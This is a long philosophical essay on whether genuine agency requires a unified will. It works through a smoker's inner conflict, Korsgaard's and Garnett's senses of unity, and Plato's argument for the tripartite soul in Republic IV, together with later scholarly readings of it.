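# Whether genuine agency requires a unified will

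## What a unified will is and what it might be needed for

An agent is something that acts, as opposed to something in which events merely happen. People are the standard example, and they often have one motive for an action and another against it. Philosophers since Plato have disagreed about how such conflict affects agency. Some hold that a person must unify her motives into a single will before anything she does counts as her action. Others think a divided person acts just as truly as a unified one, only less well, and a few doubt that anyone has a unified will.

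A smoker who wants to quit is on her third day without a cigarette. All morning she has been telling herself that she is finished with smoking. Then a colleague leaves a packet on the table and goes off to answer a call, and she takes a cigarette.

### Action and happening

Luca Ferrero's *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* (2022) starts from the everyday contrast between what a person does and what happens to them. Being knocked over by a gust of wind or having a nosebleed happens to you, while getting up again or turning your head to look at the stars is something you do. The outward movement can be the same in both cases, since a spasm can lift your arm just as high as you can. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what there is to raising your arm beyond the arm's going up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, most philosophers of action take some version of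 this as their central question.

Part of the answer is purpose. Ferrero describes someone who pursues a goal as adjusting when she meets an obstacle and stopping once she has what she was after. The smoker's reach fits this description, since she will probably try the drawer if the packet is empty and will stop looking once she has a cigarette. A cough has no such structure. The reach therefore looks like an action, but it isn't a clear example, because Ferrero also counts behaviour in the grip of a compulsion as a borderline case, alongside sneezing. The movement plainly has a goal, but it is harder to say whether that goal is the smoker's own or only that of a craving inside her.

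Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that the basic contrast between acting and undergoing cannot depend on any specially human faculty. The lecture notes *Frankfurt’s Argument from Spiders* reconstruct his argument. A spider sometimes moves its legs and sometimes merely has its legs move, and the same contrast exists in people. But spiders do not form intentions or deliberate, so intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders or in people. The same argument, with "a unified will" in place of "intention", challenges the view that acting always requires a unified will.

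Two of the steps are open to doubt. Spiders may have more going on inside them than Frankfurt assumed, and the contrast in humans may not be the same as the contrast in spiders. Ferrero leaves open whether the more complex kinds of agency add capacities to the simpler kinds or transform them. If they transform them, a person reaching for a cigarette is not just doing what a spider does with thinking added, and her action may need a kind of unity that the spider's does not.

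### Motives, intentions and the will

A motive is anything in a person that moves her to act. Most of the motives in this debate are desires, and a desire is for something the person has in mind. The smoker desires a cigarette, and she also desires to quit. Desires can conflict without anything having gone wrong, because a desire on its own doesn't settle what to do.

Unlike a desire, an intention settles what to do. Michael Bratman, whose work on planning did most to separate the two, pointed out that intentions control conduct in a way desires do not. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who wants clean teeth and knows that dentists clean them still won't go to the dentist until she intends to. Similarly, the smoker may have wanted to quit for ten years but only intended to for three days.

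A drive is a lasting disposition towards a type of activity, and its object can vary from one occasion to another. With a drive towards company, the smoker might join the other smokers in the yard this winter and a choir the next. Desires are usually thought to involve a mental representation of what the person wants, but drives need not involve one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, Kim Sterelny has argued that an explanation in terms of drives is sometimes as good as one in terms of desires.

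Philosophers have used the word "will" for several different things. Here it means a person's motives and intentions, to the extent that they determine what she does. It does not mean a separate faculty behind them.

### Three grades of agency

Much of the disagreement about unity is about which sort of agency is under discussion. Minimal agency is behaviour directed at goals, such as a cat's stalking of a bird. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, attribute it even to bacteria, which regulate their exchanges with their surroundings so as to stay in existence. Their definition already requires an agent to be a "unified entity" distinct from its environment, but this is the unity of an organism, which a bacterium can have without having anything like a will.

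Full agency is action that comes from the agent itself and not merely from some motive inside it, as when someone thinks over a job offer and accepts it. The idea arose from an objection to the standard theory of action, which derives from Donald Davidson. On that theory, roughly, a movement is an action if the agent's desires and beliefs cause it in the right way. David Velleman objected that a person can always disown the desire and belief, so their causing her arm to move does not mean that she took part. A smoker's craving, plus her belief about what is in the packet, would fully explain her arm's movement, but she might still say that the craving got the better of her.

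Alfred Mele replies that the smoker did take part, but defectively. Desires do not deliberate or decide, so a desire cannot stand in for the agent, who is just the human being who acts. On this view, Velleman has mistaken a flaw in how the smoker acts for a failure to take part at all. The reply is strong, and much of what follows depends on whether one accepts it.

Self-governed agency is action directed by standards that express the agent's own standpoint. For example, a woman who is driving home might turn down a second glass of wine because she has a policy of giving no weight to her desire for another drink when she has the car. The policy shows where she stands on her own desires, which a single decision about a job need not do. Many authors, including Bratman, do not distinguish full agency from self-governed agency. Distinguishing them allows for someone to act fully as herself on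 a matter about which she has no settled standard.

### What "unified" can mean

The smoker has one body and seems to have one stream of consciousness, since she is aware of the craving and the resolution at once, in what Derek Parfit called a single state of awareness. Neither kind of unity shows whether her will is unified, because she would also have both if she had lit the cigarette without hesitation.

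Her goals, on the other hand, are inconsistent, because she cannot both smoke the cigarette and stay off cigarettes. This alone does not divide her will, since practically everyone has desires that cannot all be satisfied. Whether it is divided depends on what she does with them. Christine Korsgaard argued in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) that a person who deliberates has to think of herself as something over and above her desires, which chooses among them rather than waiting to see which one wins. Even if the strongest desire does in fact win, it does not look that way to her as she decides. This is a further kind of unity, unity of standpoint, and someone with thoroughly inconsistent desires can have it.

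These senses are easy to confuse. Michael Garnett's *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* (2011), a critical notice of Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution*, gives the example of a terrorist organisation with a single ideology but scattered members and structure. He also notes that republican constitutions separate powers on purpose. Nobody thinks this makes them defective as constitutions, even if every constitution must be unified in some sense. An argument that agents need one kind of unity therefore does not show that they need another.

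A will can be unified at one time without being unified over time. If the smoker had stopped to think, decided to have this one cigarette, and resolved to start again tomorrow, her motives would have worked together in one decision, which is unity at a time. But that decision would not fit with the one she made three days ago, or very likely with the one she will make next week. Unity over time requires decisions that fit together across a life. Korsgaard treats the two separately for a similar reason, which is that a single body could in principle house a series of agents, each unified at its own moment.

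An agent has a unified will, in the sense used here, when she combines her motives into decisions made from one standpoint. At any given time, her decision must settle the conflict among her motives, and over time her decisions must fit with one another. She can still have conflicting desires. Having a unified will also differs from having one body or one consciousness, although some philosophers try to derive it from one or the other.

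### Three forms of the unity thesis

The unity thesis is the claim that agency requires a unified will. People who accept it can mean three rather different things.

In its strict form, the thesis is that agency requires unity, so that without a unified will there is no agent, only a collection of motives that have effects. In its graded form, more unity means more agency, so a divided person acts, but to a lesser degree than she would if her will were unified. In its ideal form, unity is an excellence in an agent, but someone can be an agent without it. Garnett suggests this last possibility when he writes that there may be unified and disunified agents just as there are clever and stupid ones, or agile and clumsy ones.

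Korsgaard combines the strict and graded forms. In a later paper on Aristotle's virtues, she writes that an object must meet the standards that define its kind "at least to some extent" to be that kind of object. For example, a house with a leaking roof is a bad house, but a heap of bricks is not a house. Applied to agents, this would mean that an agent needs some minimum of unity, and that above the minimum, more unity makes it a better agent. Garnett doubts that the comparison carries over so easily, because it takes an argument to show that unity is to agents what shelter is to houses.

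In the first version of the smoker's case, her hand moves to the packet while she is still telling herself no. On the strict form, she does not act. A craving moves her arm, and asking her why she took the cigarette is a little like asking her why she sneezed. On the graded form, she acts, but less fully than a contented smoker who lights up without inner conflict, and less fully than if she had left the packet alone. On the ideal form, she fully acts, and taking the cigarette is as much her doing as anything else she does that day, though she has a fault as an agent and would be better off without it.

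If she had instead decided to have just this one, a strict defender of the thesis could count that decision as an action, provided the thesis requires only unity at a time. If it requires unity over time, the defender has to say that the decision falls short of being an action, even though she made it calmly and on purpose.

The strict verdict on the first case is hard to believe. She reached for a cigarette, not a pencil, and would have gone on looking if the packet had been empty. If a friend asked why she did it, she could answer "I wanted one", and the friend could fairly think that a poor reason, whereas nobody has good or poor reasons for a sneeze. A defender of the strict form can weaken the claim and say that she shows minimal but not full agency. That is more plausible, but if "full agency" just means action that comes from a unified agent, the strict thesis is true by definition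 and uninformative. The defender needs some independent reason why an action that is really the agent's own should require a unified will.

### Five reasons for unity

Philosophers have offered five main reasons, and later sections take them up in detail.

- An action must be the agent's own, which means, as Korsgaard (2008), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, puts it, that it issues from the person as a whole and not from some force at work in her.
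- A person has only one body to act with, so her motives have to reach some settlement before she can do anything.
- Long projects need stable plans, because nobody can usefully book a hotel for a holiday she expects to change her mind about.
- We can ascribe beliefs and desires to something only where its behaviour forms a coherent pattern, a thought close to Daniel Dennett's view that such ascriptions are in order when they support successful predictions.
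- Incoherent action defeats itself, since each thing the agent does undoes what she did before.

These reasons do not all support the same kind of unity, or the same form of the thesis. The argument from having one body concerns unity at a single moment. The smoker may already have that, because her arm went one way, so something settled the conflict, even if it was only the strength of the craving. The argument from stable plans concerns unity over time. Someone who cannot keep to a plan will lose a great deal, but that does not show that she fails to act at any given moment. The argument from coherent patterns is different again, because a conflict can itself follow a regular pattern. A friend who knows the smoker well could predict that she will hold out until somebody leaves a packet within reach.

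The argument from self-defeat has the same limit. Garnett discusses Korsgaard's example of Jeremy, a student who sits down to study but gets restless and goes out for air. He sees a title in a bookshop window and goes in, but before he finds the book he meets a friend and goes with him to a bar. He leaves with a headache before his beer arrives, having got almost nothing done. Still, he took the walk and went into the bar, and the evening is a failure partly because he did these things. That seems to support the ideal form, or perhaps the graded one. Of the five reasons, the demand that an action be the agent's own comes closest to supporting the strict form in the smoker's case, because it gives grounds for attributing the action to her craving rather than to her.

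## Plato's argument from inner conflict to a divided soul

Anyone who blames a smoker's craving, and not the smoker, for her smoking treats the craving as distinct from the rest of her. The most famous argument for dividing a person in this way is in Book IV of Plato's *Republic* (trans. Paul Shorey, 1930). Socrates has argued that a city is just when its three classes (rulers, soldiers and producers) each do their own work. He wants to know whether a person can be just in the same way, which would require the soul to have three parts as well. The Greek word for soul, *psychē*, is broader than "mind", since every living thing has one, but here Socrates is interested in thinking, anger and desire. He asks whether we learn with one part of ourselves, get angry with another and desire food and sex with a third, or whether the whole soul is active each time.

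### The thirsty man

Some people are thirsty and yet refuse to drink. Socrates never explains exactly why, as Rachel Singpurwalla notes in *Plato's Tripartite Theory of Motivation* (2010). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* offers the modern example of someone about to have surgery. The patient's mouth is dry and there is a jug of water by the bed, but he leaves it alone because the surgeon told him to. Duncombe, in *The Role of Relatives in Plato's Partition Argument, Republic IV 436B9–439C9*, reconstructs Socrates' argument in nine steps, which come down to these:

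1. A single thing cannot do or undergo opposites at one moment, unless they concern different objects or hold of it in different respects.
2. Desiring something and rejecting it are opposites.
3. Thirst as such is a desire for drink, and for nothing more specific.
4. People are sometimes thirsty and at the same time reject drink.
5. So they desire and reject the same thing at the same time.
6. So whatever in them does the desiring and the rejecting is not a single undivided thing.

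Scholars call the opening premise the principle of opposites. Socrates concludes that something in the thirsty man's soul urges him to drink, and that something different forbids it and prevails. He attributes the refusal to calculation and the thirst to "affections and diseases", so he calls the source of the refusal "reason" and the source of the thirst "appetite".

### Testing the premises

The principle of opposites resembles the law of non-contradiction, but the law concerns statements, and rules out a statement and its denial both being true. Plato's principle concerns things and their opposite states. Duncombe points out that opposites can exclude each other without covering every case. A bath can be neither hot nor cold, and a person can neither desire a drink nor reject one. The patient has both a desire and an aversion, which is not plainly impossible in the way that both having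 and lacking a desire would be. It therefore takes more than logic to show that an undivided thing could not have both. Socrates adopts the principle only as a hypothesis, and agrees that if it turns out false, everything he derives from it fails.

Plato considers two attempts to refute this principle. In the first, a man stands still while moving his hands and head, so he seems to be at rest and in motion at once. Socrates replies that part of the man is at rest and another part is moving. The second, cleverer attempt uses a top spinning on a fixed point. The whole top seems to be both still and moving, so the reply about different parts doesn't work here. Socrates says that the top is at rest with respect to its axis, because it doesn't lean to either side, and moves with respect to its circumference, because it revolves. If it leans as it spins, it is no longer at rest in any way.

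The thirsty man's soul might be like the spinning top, with two aspects and no parts. Socrates doesn't address this objection directly, but he could reasonably reply that the top's spinning doesn't conflict with its not leaning, because spinning and leaning are different kinds of movement. Thirst and refusal do conflict, because both concern whether to drink.

Scholars also disagree about the still man. In *The Unity of the Soul in Plato's Republic*, Brown discusses interpreters such as Christopher Bobonich and Hendrik Lorenz, who hold that in this example one thing rests and a different thing moves. If the soul is like that, it looks more like several things than a whole with parts. Brown answers that Socrates rewords the principle when he comes to the thirsty man, and now denies only that a thing can do opposites "with the same part of itself", which allows one soul to do opposite things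 with different parts. Socrates' remark about an archer fits this wording, since one of the archer's hands pushes the bow away while the other draws it in.

The principle seems safe for opposite movements but doubtful for opposite forces. Barry and Nally, in *Two Kinds of Mental Conflict in Republic IV*, imagine a body without parts that stays where it is because one force pushes it and an equally strong force pulls it. The body undergoes opposites without contradiction. It would be contradictory only if the body moved both ways. The doubt about forces is awkward because Socrates describes desiring as drawing something towards oneself and rejecting as pushing it away. Barry and Nally take the example as a reason not to read those descriptions literally.

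Socrates' argument depends on his claim that thirst is simply for drink. He imagines an opponent who says that everybody desires good things, so thirst must be a desire for good drink. If the opponent were right, a man who became convinced that water was bad for him would stop wanting it. He might waver about whether it was bad, but he would not have two opposed motives. Socrates answers that thirst by itself is for drink by itself, and becomes a thirst for cold drink only when heat is added. Some scholars think this leaves room for the opponent's view, because thirst could be for drink by definition while every thirsty person in fact desires the drink as something good. Experience seems to favour Socrates, since a patient can fully accept a surgeon's warning that water is bad for him and still want it.

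Plato's argument also requires the desire and the rejection to occur at the same time. Thomas Hobbes explained mental conflict as a rapid alternation between opposed attitudes, and if he was right, the patient never has both at once. But desires can last while a person's attention is elsewhere. If the patient spends a minute worrying about the anaesthetic, he is still thirsty during that minute.

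### Leontius and the corpses

Socrates argues that anger belongs to a third part of the soul, *thumos*, usually translated as "spirit". Glaucon guesses that it belongs with appetite, and Socrates replies with a story. Leontius was walking up to Athens from its port when he noticed dead bodies at the place of execution. He wanted to look at them but was also disgusted. For a while he resisted and covered his head, but the desire was too strong, and he ran up to the corpses, opened his eyes wide and told them to take their fill of the "fine spectacle".

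Socrates takes the story of Leontius to show that anger is distinct from desire and sometimes fights it. Leontius wanted to look at the corpses and was furious with himself for wanting to. By the principle of opposites, his fury and his desire cannot come from the same part of the soul. Socrates says something similar happens whenever people give in to a desire against their better judgement and then berate themselves for it.

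Plato needs different evidence to separate spirit from reason, because the two agree in these examples. Glaucon observes that children are full of rage from birth, long before they can reason, and Socrates adds that the same is true of animals, which shows that anger can exist without reason. To show that reason can also oppose anger, Socrates quotes a line of Homer in which Odysseus beats his breast and scolds his own heart.

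The argument for separating spirit from appetite is less secure. The story shows only that Leontius's anger opposed one of his desires, and Glaucon could still say that anger is itself an appetite that clashed with another. Socrates claims that neither he nor Glaucon has ever known spirit to join the desires against reason, which would at least give it a distinctive role. But in a note on the passage, Shorey contrasts this with Euripides' Medea, who knows what harm she is about to do and finds her *thumos* stronger than her judgement. Shorey thinks that Plato means only a spirit that nothing has corrupted, and Socrates does allow that a bad upbringing can corrupt it. Spirit's loyalty to reason therefore can't distinguish it from appetite in everybody. Scholars once commonly suspected Plato of inventing the third part to suit his argument about justice, as Rothschild recounts in a dissertation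 on spirit, although more recent interpreters have taken it much more seriously.

### MacIntyre's objection

In *A Short History of Ethics* (1966), Alasdair MacIntyre objects that although the patient can't both drink and not drink, he can want both. MacIntyre's example is a man who is thirsty but suspects that the water will make him ill. The man wants to drink this very water and is also afraid to drink it. MacIntyre argues that the incompatibility is one of satisfying both desires, "not of having both desires". His objection doesn't rely on the claim that the man simply wants to quench his thirst and to stay well, two desires that don't really conflict but that he happens to be unable to satisfy together with this water.

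Barry and Nally turn the complaint into a dilemma about the word "opposites". If opposites are states that an undivided thing cannot have at the same time, Socrates has not shown that wanting to drink and wanting not to drink are opposites. If opposites are desires that a person cannot satisfy at the same time, these two certainly are opposites, but the word changes meaning between the premises, so the argument is invalid.

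Their own reply starts from the idea that a desire is partly a disposition. Fragility, for example, is a vase's disposition to break if someone drops it on a hard floor. Similarly, a man who wants to drink will drink if he has the chance, and a man who wants not to drink will refrain if he has the chance. These two claims are consistent, but the patient with the jug beside him has both chances at once, so if both claims are true of him, he will drink and not drink. This contradiction comes from his having the two desires, not from what they are desires for.

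But nobody in conflict ever does both things, as R. F. Stalley pointed out in 1975. The obvious explanation is that a stronger desire can stop a weaker one from leading to action. Barry and Nally therefore claim only that someone who wants to drink and has the chance will drink, other things being equal. This qualification seems at first to ruin the reply, because a competing desire is a standard example of other things not being equal.

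They try to rescue it by asking which other things have to be equal. At a minimum, the world outside the agent must not interfere. Socrates takes this for granted, since it would be absurd to suggest that the thirsty man goes without water because someone tackles him each time he tries to drink. Suppose the soul is simple, and consider it only as thirsty. We can understand such a soul completely without mentioning any ability to calculate. A calculated desire not to drink is therefore additional to the soul, just as the tackler is additional to the man, and Socrates may set that desire aside for the same reason. With nothing interfering, the thirsty soul drinks. By the same reasoning, a simple soul that wants not to drink refrains. So a simple soul with both desires would drink and not drink, and since that is impossible, a soul with both desires must have parts.

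This last step doesn't work. Barry and Nally have shown, at most, that a soul with thirst alone would drink and that a soul with the contrary desire alone would refrain, but the patient has both desires. If his desire not to drink belongs to the simple soul, it can block his thirst and there is no contradiction. If it lies outside that soul, then that soul is not in conflict. Similarly, in their own example of the body and the two forces, the push alone would move the body one way and the pull alone would move it the other way, but under both it stays put, and nobody infers that it has parts. They also admit that they don't defend their assumption that capacities we can conceive of independently are independent in fact, which is very close to what Socrates was trying to prove.

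A weaker version of the argument still holds. Barry and Nally observe that Socrates presents his conclusion as the best explanation of the man's conflict, and an explanation can be good even if its rivals aren't contradictory. If the surgeon postpones the operation, the patient's reason for refusing to drink disappears at once, but his thirst remains. If a nurse gives him fluids through a drip, his thirst may fade while his reason for refusing remains. Motives that come and go under such different conditions probably have different sources.

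Even then, the sources may not be the ones Socrates names. MacIntyre points out that wanting to quench one's thirst is as rational as wanting to avoid poison, and that people often decide on reflection that they need to drink. Someone with an irrational fear of poisoned water might overcome it because of a reasonable desire to drink. In that case, reflection would lead him to drink and fear would hold him back.

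### How many parts?

Plato's argument may divide the soul into too many parts, which is the problem of over-generation. In an example close to one Duncombe uses to introduce the problem, a man comes in from the cold and the only drink in the house is hot, sweet tea. He wants it because it is hot and rejects it because he can't stand sweet drinks. Both motives are appetites, so if desiring and rejecting one thing is enough to divide a soul, his appetite must itself have a part that wants the tea and a part that rejects it. Further conflicts could divide those parts again, and so on indefinitely. A part would then be little more than a single desire, and assigning a desire to a part would explain nothing about it. Socrates would also lose his comparison between the soul and a city of three classes.

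Most conflicts between appetites don't raise the problem, because they concern different things. Someone who wants both champagne and a martini does not desire and reject the same drink. Duncombe argues that Plato can treat the tea case in the same way, using his account of relatives. A relative is something that is what it is in relation to something else, as the larger is larger than the smaller. Properly specified, it relates only to its own partner. A particular father may have only sons, but as a father he is the father of offspring. Likewise, thirst as such relates to drink as such, and not to hot drink or good drink. Duncombe calls the opposite state, the rejection of drink, "dipsophobia", and argues that it also relates to drink as such, much as the archer's push and pull both relate to the bow. A person with thirst and dipsophobia therefore desires and rejects exactly the same thing,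 so his soul has parts. The man with the tea desires hot drink and rejects sweet drink. These are different objects even though one cup contains both, so the conflict does not divide his appetite.

This would spare appetite from endless division, but it may also remove the reason for dividing the thirsty man's soul. The patient rejects drinking before his operation, not drink as such, just as MacIntyre's man rejects water that might make him ill. By Duncombe's standard, each desires one thing and rejects another, so neither needs a divided soul. Duncombe recognises that the argument may produce too few parts, but holds that this problem disappears once thirst and dipsophobia have the same object. That is true of people who have dipsophobia, but someone who refuses a drink after calculating the consequences probably doesn't have it. Some conflicts within appetite, however, may meet the standard.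 A seasick passenger who hasn't eaten all day can be hungry and revolted by all food at the same time, and both states come from her body.

Other scholars restrict the kind of conflict that divides a soul. Terence Irwin, in his earlier work, and John Cooper held that the person must have a desire and also be averse to having it, as when someone wants to eat meat and is disgusted at wanting it. The man with the tea doesn't object to his wish for something hot, so his appetite remains undivided. The proposal fits Leontius well, since he was angry with himself for wanting to look, but it fits the thirsty man badly, because a patient can refuse water without minding that he is thirsty.

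Irwin later proposed that a conflict divides the soul only if it involves the agent's view of what is good or best for him. This fits the patient, who thinks it best not to drink, and it explains why a clash between a taste for heat and a distaste for sugar does not divide appetite. It is the more promising restriction, but the principle of opposites contains nothing about the good, so anyone who accepts the restriction is no longer dividing the soul by that principle alone.

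The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* article on the *Republic* explains that Socrates can use conflict to show where the soul must be divided, but not what its parts are like. For that he turns to broader patterns of character. In Books VIII and IX he distinguishes people who live for wisdom, for honour and victory, and for money, according to which part rules them. He does not insist that there are exactly three parts. In a passage that Brown quotes, the just person harmonises reason, spirit and appetite "and any others there may be in between".

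### Sources and agents

If all the premises were true, the thirsty man would have at least two sources of motivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Soul* puts the conclusion more strongly, as "at least two distinct subjects", one for the desire to drink and one for the aversion. Socrates' talk of bidding and forbidding encourages this reading, and some readers go further and think of the parts as agents. But as Brown notes, the principle of opposites establishes only that there are several things, not what they are or how they relate to each other. One of the archer's hands pushes the bow while the other draws it, though neither hand is an agent. Similarly, appetite might just be a capacity that produces desires of a certain kind. Socrates would need further evidence to show that it has aims and beliefs of its own, and he would also need to explain how the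 parts make up one soul.

MacIntyre complains that Plato's division turns conflict into a tug of war between reason and appetite, with nobody left to choose between them. That would be a serious objection if the parts were rival agents. If they are only sources of motivation, the same person can be thirsty and decide not to drink, which fits Socrates' description of people who are thirsty and refuse to drink. A smoker's craving and her resolution to quit may likewise have different sources, since only the craving depends on how long she has gone without nicotine. If she then smokes, it doesn't follow that the craving acted and she didn't.

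## How a soul with parts can still act as one

Plato needs the parts of the soul to be distinct enough to oppose each other but still belong to one person. Socrates still speaks of a single man who learns, gets angry and wants food. Whether Socrates is entitled to do so depends on what the parts are.

### Subjects or aspects

Price (2008), in *Are Plato's Soul-Parts Psychological Subjects?*, distinguishes two readings of Plato's divided soul. On the strong reading, which Christopher Bobonich and Hendrik Lorenz defend, each part is a subject with its own mental states. When a thirsty man believes that water would harm him, his appetite is thirsty and his reason holds the belief, and he is thirsty only because a part of him is. On the weak reading, the man himself is the only subject, and the parts are aspects of him, each defined by the kind of desires and beliefs it includes. He is thirsty,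 and "appetite" names the aspect of him that includes thirst. Christopher Shields defends a version of this reading in which the soul is simple and has parts only in the sense that we can think about it under different headings.

The strong reading has a good deal of textual support. Socrates says that in a moderate person all three parts share the belief that reason should rule. He also calls appetite "money-loving" because money is the best means to food, drink and sex, which suggests that appetite can work out how to get what it wants. In *Agency in Plato's Republic*, Bobonich argues that it can, using the example of an ex-smoker who works out an elaborate plan for getting cigarettes and feels a tug to take the first step, while judging throughout that it is best not to smoke. If that tug came from reason, reason would be divided against itself. Bobonich concludes that it comes from appetite,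 which must therefore grasp that the first step leads to a cigarette.

Lorenz thinks appetite is simpler than this. In his view it desires only to smoke, and draws on a representation of the whole sequence of going to the shop, buying a packet and lighting up. Bobonich replies that such a sequence can't explain how flexibly people act. A smoker who knows the shop is closed stays at home. She may remember flying across the country and buying cigarettes in an airport gift shop, but she doesn't book a flight when she runs out.

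The weak reading has textual support too. Price points out that when Socrates sums up the argument for division, he says that the soul itself calculates and thirsts with its parts. In Book IX, "a man" learns with one part and feels anger with another. *The Tripartite Soul as Metaphor* adds that Books VIII and IX treat the individual and his desires as agents, as well as the parts. If being described as an agent made something a subject, each of those desires would be a subject too, and nobody reads Plato that way.

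Bobonich accepts that the strong reading has a serious drawback. Price quotes him as saying that the theory commits Plato to "denying the unity of the person". Price himself objects that reason is aware of appetite's thirst without having to ask, and that appetite cannot hide it. If they were two subjects, this would need explaining, just as it would if two people always knew what each other wanted. Price allows that some bodily mechanism might copy the contents of each part to the others. But if three subjects interacted exactly as the states of one subject do, it is hard to see what we would gain by counting three.

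Dividing the soul into parts also risks explaining a person by means of smaller persons. Kamtekar (2006), in *Speaking with the Same Voice as Reason*, quotes Julia Annas on this problem. Plato introduced the parts to explain behaviour that shows a person isn't a real unity, but if each part has its own beliefs, desires and plans, the same problem arises for the parts. Terence Irwin adds that an appetite that chooses as a person does would seem to need its own reason, spirit and appetite, and so on without end.

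The regress objection is weaker than it looks, because the parts can be simpler than the person. Appetite might be able to plan a trip to the tobacconist but not, as the person can, to consider whether smoking is good for the whole person. In *Plato and Tripartition of Soul*, Singpurwalla describes the parts roughly this way, as capacities with limited jobs. Reason calculates in pursuit of truth, spirit gets angry and fights for victory and honour, and appetite directs a person towards things that satisfy the body. The regress threatens again if a part can conflict with itself, as appetite seems to in the hot, sweet tea case, and Bobonich concedes that no interpretation keeps the parts from splitting in every case.

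The weak reading may explain too little. If "appetite" is only a name for a family of desires, saying that thirst belongs to appetite is uninformative. Johnstone (2015) objects in *Tyrannized Souls* that the parts must at least be sources of desires. Defenders of the weak reading also have to explain why Plato so often describes the parts as if they were people or animals.

Kamtekar suggests that Plato had a practical reason for writing about the soul's parts as persons. Someone trying to control a bad temper may tell himself that the anger belongs to the child in him, who can't see things from anyone else's point of view. This lets him admit that the anger is his without endorsing it. She thinks Plato wants readers to identify with reason in the same way, and to prepare for the work of disciplining the rest. She notes that when Socrates discusses the early training of the city's guardians,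 he compares the elements of their souls to strings that need tuning, and that he fully personifies the parts only when he turns to the philosopher's virtue. This explains why Plato might write about the parts as persons without believing that they were, but it doesn't show that he didn't believe it. Bobonich's example of the ex-smoker suggests that appetite needs at least some of the abilities of an agent.

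### The unity every soul has

Brown rejects the assumption, shared by many people on both sides, that three subjects could not make up one soul. He distinguishes the unity that a few people earn by becoming virtuous from an "unearned" unity that every human soul has, however badly it is divided.

Plato needs unearned unity because he holds whole persons responsible. In the myth that ends the *Republic*, souls answer after death for what they did in life, so the responsible party can't be the combination of soul and body. Nor can it be reason alone, even though Socrates suggests that only reason survives death. Appetite or anger motivates many actions, and blaming reason for these would be like blaming a bystander or even a victim. Brown concludes that the whole soul must be responsible, so its parts must form a single soul.

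Brown explains this unity with an idea from the *Phaedrus*, where Socrates says that a speech needs parts that fit each other and the whole, as the parts of an animal do. Brown extends this to ships, bodies and souls. Things are parts of a whole if their arrangement lets the whole do its job. As with Korsgaard's house, the arrangement can be better or worse above some minimum. The job of a soul is living, so any living person's soul has enough order to be one soul. Brown doesn't think that having one body explains the unity, because Plato treats a thing's unity as internal to it and thinks that the soul rules the body. He also doesn't think the soul is just a group with shared intentions, like a parent-teacher organisation, because its parts belong together by nature, while people can found and dissolve some groups at will.

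Two causal principles provide that order:

- Desires are like a stream, so when they run strongly towards one thing they weaken towards others. If a man's love of honour grows, his other desires shrink, whereas nothing follows directly for his neighbour's.
- When one part grows strong enough to rule, reason starts to calculate that the person's good lies in what that part wants. Socrates describes a young man who sees his honour-loving father killed or ruined and decides that it is safer to pursue money.

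Together these principles give every soul a tendency towards agreement, even if few souls ever reach it. Brown thinks this explains why the whole soul is responsible for what any part does, since the other parts belong to the structure that produced the action and each could at least have been a greater obstacle. The fact that a part could have resisted more is not enough by itself, because we don't hold a guard responsible for a robbery just because he could have put up more of a fight. The principle about reason gives a better ground. If a man's reason has spent years adjusting its idea of the good to suit his love of money, it has contributed to his greed. This covers settled character better than sudden lapses, since a smoker who takes a cigarette while still telling herself no has not yet changed her mind about what is good.

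Unearned unity is a low standard, since in Brown's view even the most corrupt soul never becomes so divided that it stops being active. If agency requires only this much unity, every living person has it, and the strict form of the unity thesis excludes nobody.

### The unity that virtue earns

Plato defines justice in a person as each part of the soul doing its own work. Reason rules, because it can know what is good for each part and for the whole. Spirit supports reason, and appetite does not try to take over. Socrates says the just person tunes the three parts like the high, low and middle notes of a scale and "becomes entirely one thing out of many". A soul can be more or less unified, and a virtuous soul is the most unified.

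It matters how reason rules. Socrates criticises the man he calls oligarchic, who lives for money and keeps his worse desires down by compulsion and fear instead of persuading them that it is "better not" to act or taming them with reason. The criticism seems to imply that a better person could persuade them. Charles Kahn objects that Socrates says only that this man never tried to persuade his appetites, not that appetites can judge what is good. Bobonich replies that it would be pointless to criticise someone for failing to do the impossible.

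He explains persuasion with simple cases. If I want some bread and learn that it has gone off, I usually stop wanting it, though I'm still as hungry. Reason might also change what a hungry person wants to eat by persuading appetite that a smaller meal is healthier. Both cases involve what Socrates calls necessary desires, which we can't get rid of or which do us good. The oligarchic man has to deal with unnecessary desires for unlimited pleasure, and Bobonich thinks that even a just person couldn't do much to persuade those. She is better off because a good upbringing has left her with few of them.

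Ruling well therefore still involves some force. In Book IX Socrates compares reason to a farmer who tends the gentle heads of a many-headed beast and stops the savage ones from growing. Kamtekar finds the same mixture of care and force in the *Phaedrus*, where a charioteer hauls on the bit until the bad horse's mouth bleeds. The horse eventually heeds his warnings, but later it pleads again for "a little fun". A just person can also have unruly desires. She is unified because the rest of her accepts reason's rule and benefits from it.

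This agreement may have a limit. Bobonich argues that the lower parts can never grasp what reason values most, because the senses cannot reveal it. They can believe that reason's rule is good for them, but they cannot share its motive for ruling. Even the most unified person in the *Republic* would then contain parts alien to her.

### Money, freedom and lust

Books VIII and IX describe four kinds of person who fall short of justice, each worse than the one before. The best of them lives for honour. The other three are harder cases for the idea of a unified soul.

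The oligarchic man has a clear aim and pursues it with discipline. His appetite rules, his reason and spirit serve it, and he refuses himself expensive pleasures. Socrates nevertheless describes him as "not one but in a way twofold". Brown points out that Socrates says an oligarchic city is two cities, one of the rich and one of the poor, but hedges about the soul. A person's reason tends to adopt the aims of whatever rules him, whereas a city's poor don't come to accept the rule of the rich just because the rich are in power. So the oligarchic man has one soul and lacks only the unity that comes from virtue. His actions may be consistent, since he gives in to his worse desires only when doing so doesn't risk his money. He is divided because he restrains those desires without changing them.

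The democratic man has no such discipline. One day he drinks heavily to flute music, and another day he drinks only water and diets. He takes up exercise, then idleness, then something he believes to be philosophy, and he jumps up in political meetings to say whatever occurs to him. In *Anarchic Souls*, Johnstone (2013) argues that his interests are too varied for him to be ruled by appetite, as many scholars say he is. On Johnstone's reading, the man's soul is "anarchic": each desire rules for a while, in that he makes satisfying it his overriding goal until another comes along.

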